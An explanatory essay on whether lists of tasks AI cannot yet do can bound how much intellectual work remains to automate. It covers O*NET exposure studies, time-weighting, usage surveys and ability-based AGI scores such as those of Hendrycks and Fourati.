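# Can a list of the tasks AI still cannot do show how much intellectual work is left to automate?

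## What a list of remaining tasks is supposed to show

Intellectual work is work whose product is information, a judgement or a decision, such as a legal opinion or a budget forecast. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers estimate how much of it artificial intelligence has yet to take over by breaking the work into parts, checking which parts AI systems can do, and counting the rest. People tend to quote the count as a single figure for the share of a job, or of an economy's office work, that AI can or cannot do.

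In 2025, Steve Newman complained in Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* that people were forecasting AI that could do everything humans do, though nobody in the field had described what humans do. One forecast he cited was a guess by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would match Nobel laureates across many fields in 2026 or 2027. Newman started his own description with paid jobs that have no substantial physical component, because most of what people hope or fear AI will do is work someone is now paid to do. He named seventeen such jobs, from therapist to chief executive, admitted that the list surely had "gaping holes", and then discussed the capabilities he thought AI lacked. He also conceded that a list of jobs alone doesn't show when AI will do them.

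Newman thought the missing description undermined all forecasts of AI progress, which is probably too strong. A forecaster can extend a measured trend without an inventory of human work, but needs one to tell how far along the trend AI could do all of that work.

### Terms

Leslie (2026) remarks in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI* that arguments over what AI can do tend to turn into arguments over definitions. Sceptics who used to deny that AI could reason say they meant something else by reasoning, now that it solves problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. A list of remaining tasks avoids this problem only if its makers choose the tasks and define success before anyone runs a test.

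The usual definition of a task comes from labour economics. In *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, Autor (2013) defines it as "a unit of work activity that produces output" and distinguishes it from a skill, which is a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. For example, checking a contract is a task, and knowing contract law is part of the skill it requires. A task inventory is a list meant to cover the tasks or abilities that make up a job, a field or all intellectual work. The best-known source is O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. If an inventory lists abilities instead of tasks, someone must also work out which products each ability is enough to produce.

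AI fully automates a task when it does the task with no human work, and partially automates it when it reduces the human work involved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, reviewed the literature on predicting automation and found that much of it does not carefully distinguish between full automation, partial automation and deskilling, where technology lets a less skilled person do the task. Two cases in the review show why these distinctions matter. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support agents by 14%, apparently by bringing weaker agents up to the level of the best, and the agents kept doing the job. After Google introduced AI translation in 2016 and 2017, the value of online translators' transactions in the affected language pairs fell by about 30% relative to other pairs. That looks like full automation of the easier translations, though nobody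 knows how much customers then had to correct themselves.

The remaining share is the fraction of the work that AI cannot yet do to a stated standard, with tasks weighted in a stated way, most simply by working time. If the standard is full automation, a report that AI drafts but a person must correct counts as remaining. Given what people have listed and checked, the lower bound is the smallest the remaining share can be, and the upper bound is the largest.

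### The argument in six premises

People who quote a figure for the work left seldom spell out how they got from the list to the figure. Written out, the argument needs six premises:

1. Skilled work divides into items that someone can list.
2. The list covers the work.
3. Tests sort the items correctly into those AI can do and those it cannot.
4. Doing every item amounts to doing the whole.
5. The list stays fixed while AI improves.
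6. The remaining share converts into a length of time.

Economists often treat work as divisible into separate tasks. *Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) models production in every industry as the completion of a range of tasks, which firms can assign to workers of different skill types or to capital, meaning machines and software. Autor likewise describes an occupation as a bundle of tasks. In his formal model, each task is a point on the line from 0 to 1, and the points together make up all of production. That list is complete by definition, but one compiled by interviewing workers may omit tasks, so its completeness needs separate evidence.

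The same model is a warning against reading a share of tasks as a share of output. Write y(i) for the amount of task i that gets done and Y for total output. In the version that Autor concentrates on,

ln Y = ∫ ln y(i) di, taken over all tasks from 0 to 1.

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so output falls to zero if any share of the tasks, however small, is left undone. An AI system that could do 84% of the tasks would therefore produce nothing on its own. This result depends on the formula. Other versions of the model make it easier to substitute one task for another, but a small share of undone tasks can still greatly limit output.

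Autor also questions the fourth premise, conjecturing that employers cannot separate many of the tasks in a job without a substantial drop in quality. His example is a software company's support technician who knows only what is on the screen and reads it aloud. An AI system might pass "look up known faults" and "talk politely to customers" as separate items and still give poor technical support.

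Autor expects the list of remaining tasks to change. New products and techniques bring new tasks, which often go to people first because people can improvise, and machines take them over once someone has reduced them to a procedure. If he is right, a list made today leaves out work that does not exist yet. A test of what AI can do also does not establish what employers will use it for, because that depends partly on cost. Nissan used robots extensively in its Japanese car plants but far less in India, where labour was cheap, although the same technology was available in both places.

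Converting a share of tasks into years requires a forecast of the pace of progress. Epoch AI sorted the prediction methods into three families: rating the features of tasks, matching task descriptions to patents, and asking experts for forecasts. Only the expert surveys yielded dates. The other methods rank tasks by their relative susceptibility to automation, so getting a date from them means adding that forecast.

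Some conclusions need fewer than six premises. One well-described item and a sound test of it are enough to support the claim that at least something remains. The claim that no more than a given share remains also requires an estimate of coverage, and the parts must add up to the whole. Turning that share into a forecast requires the fifth and sixth premises too.

### One failure against a clean sheet

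A single task that AI still cannot do is enough to show that the share of work left to automate is above zero, even if the list leaves out nearly everything else people do. Some users keep lists of such failures. Willison (2024) passes on the advice of Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, to keep an "impossibility list" of things that AI cannot do but almost can, and to retry them on each new model. Such a list cannot show how much AI can do, because its owner picked the items for being failures.

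The claim that no other tasks remain covers every task that nobody wrote down. Showing that AI can do a thousand tasks does not establish this claim unless those tasks make up all intellectual work.

However, the failure has to be confirmed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a success shows a system can do a task, but a failure leaves the question open, because further training, better tools or a new way of prompting may let the system succeed. In one computer security benchmark they cite, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. After another team built better tooling around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

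It is easier to show that AI can do a given task than to show that it cannot. A single success shows that it can, whereas "AI cannot do this" is a claim about every set-up that anyone might try. A confirmed failure can therefore only mean that serious attempts, using the best set-ups known at a stated date, have not succeeded. Barnett and Thiergart describe passed tests as a lower bound on what AI can do, which is also an upper bound on what is left for people. They caution that even when AI passes, the test task is a proxy, and skill shown in a controlled setting may not carry over to the real job.

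### The formula for the bounds

Let c be coverage, the share of the actual work that the inventory lists, and let f be the share of the listed work that AI fails. All the work then falls into three parts. A share cf is on the list and AI fails it, a share c(1 − f) is on the list and AI passes it, and a share 1 − c is missing from the list. Write u for the fraction of the missing work that AI cannot do. The remaining share R is

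R = cf + (1 − c)u.

Nobody has tested the missing work, so u could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

cf ≤ R ≤ cf + (1 − c),

provided the checks are right. The gap between the bounds is 1 − c, exactly the part of the work that the list leaves out. The upper bound also equals 1 − c(1 − f), which is all the work except what AI has passed.

Suppose a list of a policy analyst's tasks covers 32 hours of her 40-hour week, or 80% of her working time. It has ten tasks that take 3.2 hours each, including summarising new legislation and checking the figures in a draft. AI can do eight of them but fails at two, such as negotiating wording with another department and presenting a recommendation to a committee. A reader would infer from the list that 20% of her work remains, but the actual share also depends on the 8 hours she spends on unlisted work, such as noticing that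 a minister's request rests on a misunderstanding. The share is 16% (6.4 hours) if AI can do all of the unlisted work and 36% (14.4 hours) if it can do none of it.

The same problem arises in surveys when some people do not answer. Manski (2026) derives the same kind of bound for this case in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. With no assumptions about the people who did not answer, the range for a population share is as wide as the fraction of missing answers. To get a single number, researchers commonly assume that the missing answers are like the observed ones. The analyst's 20% rests on the same kind of assumption, that AI fails a fifth of her unlisted hours, just as it fails a fifth of her listed ones (u = f). Under what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger.

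The assumption looks doubtful for task lists, because people write down the work they can describe, much as Newman said AI tests measure what is easy to measure. If the unlisted hours are at least as hard for AI as the listed ones, the analyst's range becomes 20% to 36%, and the figure taken from the list is the best case. But the unlisted work might instead be easier for AI, since people also tend to leave out tasks such as forwarding emails and renaming files, which AI can do.

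An old objection to such bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran had come to hold this view by 1977, although he had helped propose a similar worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954. Manski replies that when the range is wide, researchers should accept that they cannot conclude as much as they would like. The objection matters more when the list covers less of the worker's time. The analyst's range still rules out that AI can do nearly all of her job or almost none of it. If the list covered 30% of her time and the test results were the same, the range would run from 6% to 76% and rule out very little.

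Asking a thousand more analysts to use the same ten-item list would not narrow the range, because they would all leave out the same kind of work. Better AI would not narrow it either. If AI passed all ten tasks, the range would be 0% to 20%, as wide as before.

The result also depends on f, which has to be a share of time, not a count of items. If the two failed tasks had taken up half of the listed hours, the range would be 40% to 60%. If one of the two failures had been due to a poor set-up of the kind Barnett and Thiergart describe, the range would be 8% to 28%.

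The analyst's case is easier than a real one in one respect, because we know how much of her time the list covers. In practice coverage has to be estimated, since nobody has a count of the hours an inventory misses, as a survey researcher has of the people who did not answer. If her employer knew only that the list covers between 60% and 90% of her time, the same eight passes and two failures would mean that anywhere from 12% to 52% of her work is left to automate.

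## Task lists built from occupations

The policy analyst's ten-item list is made up. Researchers who need a real list, for her job or for every job in a country, usually take it from the US Labor Department's O*NET database, which divides American work into 1,016 occupations and lists about nineteen tasks for each. The total changes as the department revises the database, from 19,265 tasks in release 27.2 to 18,796 in release 30.2.

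O*NET also surveys people who do the jobs. According to *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), these workers report whether each task is relevant to their job, how often they do it (in seven steps from yearly or less to hourly or more), and how important it is on a scale of 1 to 5. The survey does not define importance. A task counts as core if at least 67% of the workers find it relevant and its importance averages 3 or more. Other tasks are supplemental.

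Each task in O*NET belongs to a single occupation. To make occupations comparable, O*NET links most tasks to "detailed work activities", which are worded to fit several jobs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,040 of these, which O*NET groups into 332 intermediate activities, then into 37 broader ones, and finally into nine. O*NET also describes the abilities each occupation requires, and some researchers use these abilities instead of tasks.

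The choice of level matters because one label can cover different work. The detailed activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques for gamblers in person and an online merchant who e-mails customers to confirm their orders. Rating the activity once gives both workers the same score.

### Rating whole jobs

The first estimate of how much of the economy AI could automate was based on whole occupations rather than tasks. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers which of 70 occupations technology could already fully automate or soon would. They fitted a regression that predicted the answers from nine O*NET ratings of things machines did badly, and used it to score all the other occupations. The ratings broadly covered perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. Frey and Osborne put about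 47% of US employment at high risk, meaning a score above 70%. The 47% figure is often quoted, and Epoch AI's review rounds it to half.

Three years later, Melanie Arntz and colleagues estimated that 9% of jobs were automatable across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They estimated how automatable each job's mix of tasks was by combining Frey and Osborne's scores with a survey in which workers described their own tasks, without any new evidence about AI.

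The unit changed the answer because both studies counted jobs above a threshold. Suppose ten bookkeepers share a job title. Five of them mostly enter invoices, and AI could do 90% of their work. The other five spend much of the week explaining accounts to clients, and AI could do 60% of theirs. The average is 75%, so a researcher who scores the occupation as a whole puts all ten bookkeepers at high risk, while one who scores each job puts only five there. AI could do the same amount of bookkeeping in either case. (Frey and Osborne's scores are probabilities and not shares of work, but a threshold has the same effect on them.)

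The studies also covered different countries, so rating tasks instead of occupations may not explain the whole drop from 47% to 9%. But Epoch AI found that task-based studies typically reported far fewer high-risk jobs than Frey and Osborne did.

Neither figure measures the share of work left to automate. If AI could do 60% of the work in every job, no job would cross the 70% threshold for high risk, even though most of the work could be automated. Arntz's 9% therefore does not show that 91% of work is safe.

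### Rating tasks by the time AI saves

Later studies mostly report exposure, a rating of how far AI could perform or speed up a task. The best-known method comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, three of whom worked at OpenAI. Their test is whether access to a large language model would cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half, with no loss of quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Raters choose among three labels:

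- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone, through a chat window, halves the time.
- E2, exposure with software: the model alone does not halve the time, but additional software that someone could build on top of it would.

Both humans and GPT-4 applied the test. The researchers labelled the activities that plainly needed physical work, and contractors with experience reviewing OpenAI's models labelled the rest. The human raters mostly rated detailed activities, often without knowing which occupations these belonged to. GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation.

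The researchers calculate three scores from the labels: α counts only E1 tasks, β adds E2 tasks at half weight, and ζ counts E1 and E2 tasks equally. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks given twice the weight of supplemental ones. Suppose an occupation has three core tasks, labelled E1, E2 and E0, and two supplemental tasks, both labelled E1. The weights are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 8, so α is (2 + 1 + 1)/8, or 50%, β is 62.5% and ζ is 75%.

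Over all US tasks, the human ratings put α at 15% and ζ at 47%, while GPT-4's ratings put them at 14% and 56%. On the middle score, 80% of workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed.

People's and GPT-4's ratings were closer on average than they were individually. The two agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but each called only about one task in seven exposed, and random labels at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their direct-exposure ratings was only 0.22, though it was much higher, at 0.65, for the widest score.

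GPT-4 rated climate change policy analysts and 85 other occupations as fully exposed on the widest score. Human raters found 15 fully exposed occupations in all. If GPT-4's rating of the analysts is right, suitable software could at least halve the time an analyst spends on each of her tasks, but she might still have some work to do on every one. Eloundou and colleagues say that their measure does not distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that displaces them.

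Exposure scores can therefore give only a lower bound on the share of tasks left to automate. If AI cannot halve the time a task takes, it cannot do the task without human work, so every unexposed task remains under the standard of full automation. That leaves at least 53% of listed tasks by the human ratings and at least 44% by GPT-4's. The exposed tasks may all remain too, so the upper bound stays at 100%.

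Even the lower bound goes out of date quickly. It depends on guesses made in 2023 about software that nobody had built, by raters who had in mind language models like those then available through ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues cite later work in which the same method gave notably different scores for more recent models. The lower bound also includes physical work and counts tasks rather than hours.

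### Disagreement between the ratings

How exposed an occupation appears depends heavily on the method used to measure exposure. Epoch AI compared several methods and found "remarkably little agreement". Among the measures focused on AI, the two that agreed most both dated from 2018. One, by Edward Felten and colleagues, linked AI test results to the abilities that occupations require. For the other, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues had crowdworkers rate activities for their suitability for machine learning. Each measure explained only 8% of the variance in the other, a correlation of about 0.28. The remaining AI measures did not correlate with one another at all.

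So different measures can rank different occupations as the most exposed. Despite the low agreement, one measure could still be accurate, or each could capture a different kind of exposure. Epoch AI also put all the measures on a common scale before comparing them, which removed their averages, so the comparison does not show whether they agree on the total share of work AI can do. Two measures could both put that share at 40% but disagree on which work it includes. The comparison also left out the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who had not released their data.

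Some evidence suggests that exposure measures do agree. Eloundou and colleagues found that a set of earlier measures, together with wages, explained 60% to 72% of the variation in their own scores. Much of that probably comes from the difference between desk work and manual work, since the predictors included robot exposure and routine manual work, which were strongly associated with lower scores. The measures may agree much less within intellectual work. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed a number of exposure measures and found that they converge on high-wage jobs, but that broad pattern still leaves plenty of room for disagreement about particular jobs.

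Ratings also depend on what the rater assumes about local conditions. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to classify the same 18,797 O*NET tasks for 124 economies. The model judged whether current technology, including robots and ordinary software, could feasibly take over a non-trivial part of the labour in each task under local conditions. The exposed share ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Because the task list was the same for every country, the whole difference came from the conditions.

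### Splitting and weighting the items

Even if everyone agreed on what AI can do, the remaining share would depend on how finely the list divides the work and how much each item counts. AI failed two of the policy analyst's ten tasks, each of which takes 3.2 hours. Suppose a more meticulous author replaces one of the two, the committee presentation, with five items: delivering the talk, reading the mood of the room, answering questions, dealing with an objection, and agreeing the next step with the chair. If AI fails all five, it fails six of the fourteen items now on the list, and a plain count raises the remaining share of the listed work from 20% to 43%, although neither the job nor the AI has changed. Splitting a task that AI passes, such as summarising new legislation, into five items would instead have lowered the share to 14%.

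A finer list can also be more accurate. If half of the 3.2 hours had gone into drafting slides, which AI can do, the original item would have wrongly added those 1.6 hours to the failed time. Listing the slides separately would cut the failed time from 6.4 hours to 4.8, which is 15% of the listed hours.

Weighting by time removes the distortion, because the five new items still take 3.2 hours in total. Weighting by wages gives the same answer as time if the analyst earns one salary for everything she does, but a different one if each task counts at what her employer would pay to hire someone for that task alone. If the two failed tasks would cost $80 an hour and the other eight $40, the failed work comes to $512 out of $1,536, or 33%. If the failed tasks rate 5 each for importance and the others average 3.75, the failed tasks account for 10 points out of 40, or 25%. The table also shows each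 figure after the split, assuming all five new items rate 5 for importance.

| How items count | Remaining share, ten items | Remaining share, fourteen items |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 20% | 43% |
| By working time | 20% | 20% |
| By cost of hiring for the task | 33% | 33% |
| By importance rating | 25% | 50% |

When tasks are weighted by hours or dollars, splitting a task into pieces doesn't change its total weight. But with importance ratings, someone who splits an important task into two or three unintentionally doubles or triples its influence, because each piece gets its own rating. The core and supplemental weights that Eloundou and colleagues use have the same weakness.

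The natural way to measure how much human work is left is to weight tasks by the time they take, but O*NET does not record time. It records frequency, which can mislead. Suppose that in a five-day week the analyst logs two requests a day, at fifteen minutes each, and writes one briefing that takes five hours. She logs requests ten times as often as she writes briefings, but spends half as much time on them.

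Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated the missing durations for nearly 18,000 tasks. They write the daily time on a task as

s = w × f,

where f is how many times a day a worker does it, which they derive from O*NET's frequency answers, and w is how long it takes each time. They first tried asking a language model for w directly, but the answers could add up to more hours than people work. So they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 an easier question, which of two tasks takes longer to do once, and turned its answers into a ranking for each occupation. An optimisation program then looked for durations that fitted the ranking and made the times for all the tasks sum to seven hours.

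The new weights greatly changed the exposure of some occupations. Massage therapists had 44% of their tasks exposed, including treatment plans and record-keeping, but those took only 16% of their time. Only 37% of actuaries' tasks were exposed, but these included analysing statistics and calculating premiums, and they took 89% of the working day. Measured by time, 11% of an actuary's work is beyond the reach of AI, mostly negotiating terms, explaining contract changes to customers and testifying before public agencies. Measured by number of tasks, the figure is 63%. Of the 25 most exposed occupations under the older weights, 11 dropped off the list, nine of them clerical or customer service jobs.

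These are still estimates. For 64% of occupations, no set of durations fit the whole ranking, so the researchers had to drop part of it. They checked the rankings against 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, including lawyers and software developers, and found correlations of 0.50 to 0.66, about the same as between a single worker and the group. The five did not include actuaries or massage therapists. The seven-hour total is also an assumption, which sets aside one hour of an eight-hour day for breaks, commuting and any work missing from O*NET. The method therefore estimates how the listed tasks divide the time, but doesn't measure how much work the list leaves out.

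Weighting matters less for some other results. Eloundou and colleagues saw no significant change in their findings when they used O*NET's importance scores as weights, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found the same 25 least exposed occupations after switching to weights based on time. The choice of weights is most likely to mislead when someone quotes a figure for one occupation.

### Exposure and actual use

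Bick and colleagues collected data on what people use AI for, whereas an exposure score is a judgement about what AI could do. In four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed American workers the ten most important detailed activities for their occupation and asked which they did and which they regularly used generative AI to help with. Workers reported doing 4.7 of the ten on average.

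By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but use was limited on any one task. Fewer than 3% of activities had more than half of their workers using AI. The highest rate was 61%, for both reading documents to gather technical information and preparing research reports.

These data provide the outside check that Epoch AI's comparison lacked, at least for predicting use. The measure by Brynjolfsson and colleagues explained 0.6% of the variation in use across occupations, and a later version of the one by Felten and colleagues explained 53%. The two measures that agreed best in 2018 were therefore the worst and the best predictors. The widest score from Eloundou and colleagues explained 50% of the variation across occupations and 44% across tasks.

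Large gaps remained between predicted and actual use. That widest score predicted that 54% of receptionists and information clerks would be using AI, but 7.6% were. For checking documents for accuracy or compliance, the predicted rate was 28% and the actual rate was 8%. Use was higher than predicted for researching laws and precedents, where half of the people who do this task used AI for it, compared with a predicted 28%.

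We cannot tell from the low rates alone which tasks AI cannot do, because a low rate can come from either a small gain in productivity or large obstacles to using AI. Bick and colleagues set out a simple model in which a worker uses AI for a task only if the gain outweighs the obstacles she faces. Some obstacles come from the task, such as a rule against putting confidential data into a chatbot, and others come from the worker, such as never having learned to use the tools.

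Their data suggest that whether AI is used for a task depends heavily on who is doing it. For about 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people doing the task used AI and more than half did not. If AI could not help with a task, almost no one would use it there. The task alone explained only 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it, while the task and the worker together explained 44%. Some of the difference between workers may come from the work itself, because detailed activities are broad and two people who select the same one may do quite different things. But using AI for some tasks also seems to make people more likely to use it for others. To isolate this effect, Bick and colleagues used the usual adoption rates of a worker's other tasks. They found that a rise of ten percentage points in AI use on those tasks went with a rise of five to seven points on the task in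 question.

Recording service or repair activities is at the bottom of the table. None of the sampled workers who do this task used AI for it, even though a language model can write up a repair. The survey reported rates based on as few as 20 answers, so the zero may be partly chance. Technicians may also have a form that takes only a minute to fill in, which would give them little reason to use AI.

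High use can overstate how much of a task AI has automated. The survey asked whether AI helped, so the 61% who use it to read technical documents may still do most of the reading themselves. A worker's report of use is good evidence that, in their opinion, AI automates part of the task, but it doesn't show whether AI can do all of it.

Conversation logs from AI companies directly record what people typed, but they may not show which job tasks people were doing. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with published classifications of chats from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which assign each chat to O*NET activities. The correlations with the survey were 0.11, 0.34 and 0.10, and the companies' data agreed little better with one another. One reason is that a chat does not usually reveal the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks for help with a dataset, O*NET would count this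 as researching a topic in her field, but a classifier will probably label it as analysing data, which O*NET does not list for her job. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats were classified as editing written materials, an activity that O*NET lists only for occupations with 2.4% of workers.

The share of chats devoted to a task also combines three quantities: how common the task is, what fraction of the people doing it use AI, and how many chats each use takes. If each use takes one chat, a task that 1% of workers do, all of them with AI, produces as many chats as a task that 10% of workers do, a tenth of them with AI. The logs do not include people who did the work without AI, so these two cases look the same in them.

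Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports how 1,106 employed American adults answered a question closer to full automation in July 2026: whether AI now handled all or nearly all of a task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. One in five said this had happened for at least one of ten tasks. The most common was analysing data, at 7.1% of respondents, followed by reading work documents at 5.7% and maintaining records at 5.3%. These percentages are shares of everyone surveyed, including people who never had such a task to hand over, and they exclude work that people used to do themselves and now give to AI.

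## Lists built from mental abilities

O*NET lists nearly 19,000 tasks and may still miss much of what people do at work. But those tasks may draw on only a few mental abilities. A clerk who answers a complaint, an analyst who summarises a bill and a lawyer who explains a contract must all understand and compose language. If a dozen or so abilities were enough for all intellectual work, researchers could test AI on each and infer how well it would do tasks that nobody has written down.

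*Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) gives another reason to work with abilities. Few jobs require playing Go or poker, but an AI system that plays them well must be able to remember, learn and plan, and these abilities are useful at work. Results from games can therefore provide some evidence about tasks for which nobody has built an AI system.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

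Most ability lists for AI borrow from a theory of human intelligence named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for identifying a few hidden quantities that would explain the correlations among many test scores.

Suppose several hundred people take four tests: vocabulary, reading comprehension, rotating shapes in the mind, and finding a path through a maze. The two verbal tests correlate at 0.7, and so do the two spatial ones, but each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.3. The simplest explanation is that people have a verbal ability and a spatial ability, each of which affects two of the tests. The 0.3 correlation suggests that the two abilities are related, which psychologists explain by a more general ability that affects both.

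Psychologists have applied this method to collections of ability tests for over a century. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes Kevin McGrew's version as having three levels. General intelligence, known as g, is at the top. The middle level has 16 broad abilities, such as short-term memory and visual processing, and the bottom level has more than 80 narrow ones.

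### A score out of 100

McGrew is also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which turns the model into a test for AI. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It counts ten abilities, worth 10 points each, and describes tasks that a grader can put to an AI system by hand.

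| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The tasks include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and formatting a balance sheet to match a standard discussed that week. There seem to be no published scores for later models. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only these two in August 2026.

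The 43 points that GPT-5 missed do not mean that 43% of intellectual work was left to automate. Planning is worth one point, the same as keeping a musical beat or moving a mouse pointer accurately, and few employers would value the three equally. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that their score does not directly predict automation.

These lists also leave out domain-specific knowledge, such as what a tax lawyer knows about tax law. It is one of six sensory, motor or field-specific abilities that they drop from McGrew's 16 broad abilities. Leaving it out is sensible when defining general intelligence, but skilled work depends heavily on it.

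Other researchers would drop different abilities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, doubt that working memory and processing speed mean much for a machine. Without those two, GPT-5 would score 50 out of 80, or 63%.

### What an average hides

A total can also look respectable when an ability is missing altogether. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up the ten scores lets strength in one ability make up for failure in another. He prefers a family of averages that becomes stricter as a number p falls. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is

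M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

When p = 1, the generalized mean is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores.

Three hypothetical AI systems have scores for reasoning and memory only. The first scores 50 on both, the second 90 and 10, and the third 100 and 0. All three have an arithmetic mean of 50. The geometric mean is 50 for the first, but 30 for the second (the square root of 90 × 10) and 0 for the third.

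Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24% and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (His starting figure for GPT-5 is a point above the published total.)

These results depend on how Fourati treats zeros. GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0 because it scored 0 for memory storage, but Fourati reports 16% because he replaced the zero with a tiny positive number. A number a million times smaller would have given about 4%. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to the weakest ability. If GPT-5 had scored 3 out of 10 for memory storage, as in a simulation by Fourati, the arithmetic mean of its published scores would have risen from 57% to 60%, and the geometric mean from 0% to 54%.

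Fourati argues that the lower figures fit other evidence. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning problems, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a different hard benchmark. But a benchmark score depends on how hard its makers chose to make the questions, so a close match with one score is weak support for the lower figures.

The objection is sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept it. They say that a system with 90% overall but a score of zero for memory storage would have a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total. Systems with similar totals can also have different strengths even when no ability is missing. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several mental abilities, models with similar overall scores had visibly different profiles across seven categories.

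Neither kind of mean measures the share of work that remains. The arithmetic mean would be about right if every task needed only one ability and each ability were used in the same amount of work. If every task needed all ten, one missing ability would leave all the work undone, and the geometric mean would correctly be zero. Real tasks fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Comparing AI with a sample of people

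*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind framework that gives a profile of an AI system's abilities instead of a single total score. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

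Under the protocol, evaluators first test the AI system on a range of tasks for each faculty, using questions kept private so that the system cannot have seen the answers. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty.

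DeepMind had not measured any real system this way when it published the framework in March 2026. The three profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests leave large gaps in coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they were working with academics to fill those gaps.

A percentile is easier to interpret than a point score, but its meaning depends on the comparison group. A system that reasons better than 60% of adults with a secondary education might still reason worse than most patent lawyers. Burnell and colleagues also say that researchers have not yet established how each faculty relates to performance on practical tasks.

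### Matching abilities to tasks

Tolan and colleagues had already tried in 2021 to connect mental abilities with work. They took 59 generic tasks from O*NET and two surveys of workers, and asked six annotators which of 14 mental abilities each task absolutely required. The annotators answered independently, discussed the results and answered again. An ability counted as required if at least two of the six chose it.

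Calculating prices or budgets required only quantitative and logical reasoning. Writing letters or e-mails required two abilities, one for understanding and composing language and one for communication. Resolving conflicts and negotiating required seven, including planning, self-control and understanding what other people think.

Such a table shows why we cannot simply count missing abilities. Five of the tasks are writing letters, calculating prices, using advanced mathematics, negotiating and teaching. An AI system with 13 of the 14 abilities would fail one of these five, negotiating, if the missing ability were planning, but four if it were understanding and composing language.

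The table also depends on what the annotators thought a task involved. None of them thought that writing a letter absolutely requires understanding other people's minds, although someone writing to reject a grant application may spend most of her time thinking about how the applicant will take it.

Tolan and colleagues linked the same 14 abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. Because scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, they measured research activity rather than AI performance, counting how often each benchmark appeared in an archive of documents about AI. In the years up to 2018, activity was high for visual processing and almost zero for social interaction and metacognition. Their final scores rank doctors, teachers and office clerks as more exposed than cleaners and waiters. The scores don't measure how much of a doctor's work AI could do, because a benchmark can appear in many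 papers while every system is still failing it.

Even a perfect table of the abilities people need for each task might be wrong about machines, which may not need all the same abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds for a missing ability "capability contortions". For example, programmers make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by putting an entire codebase into its prompt, and developers make up for unreliable recall by giving the model a search tool.

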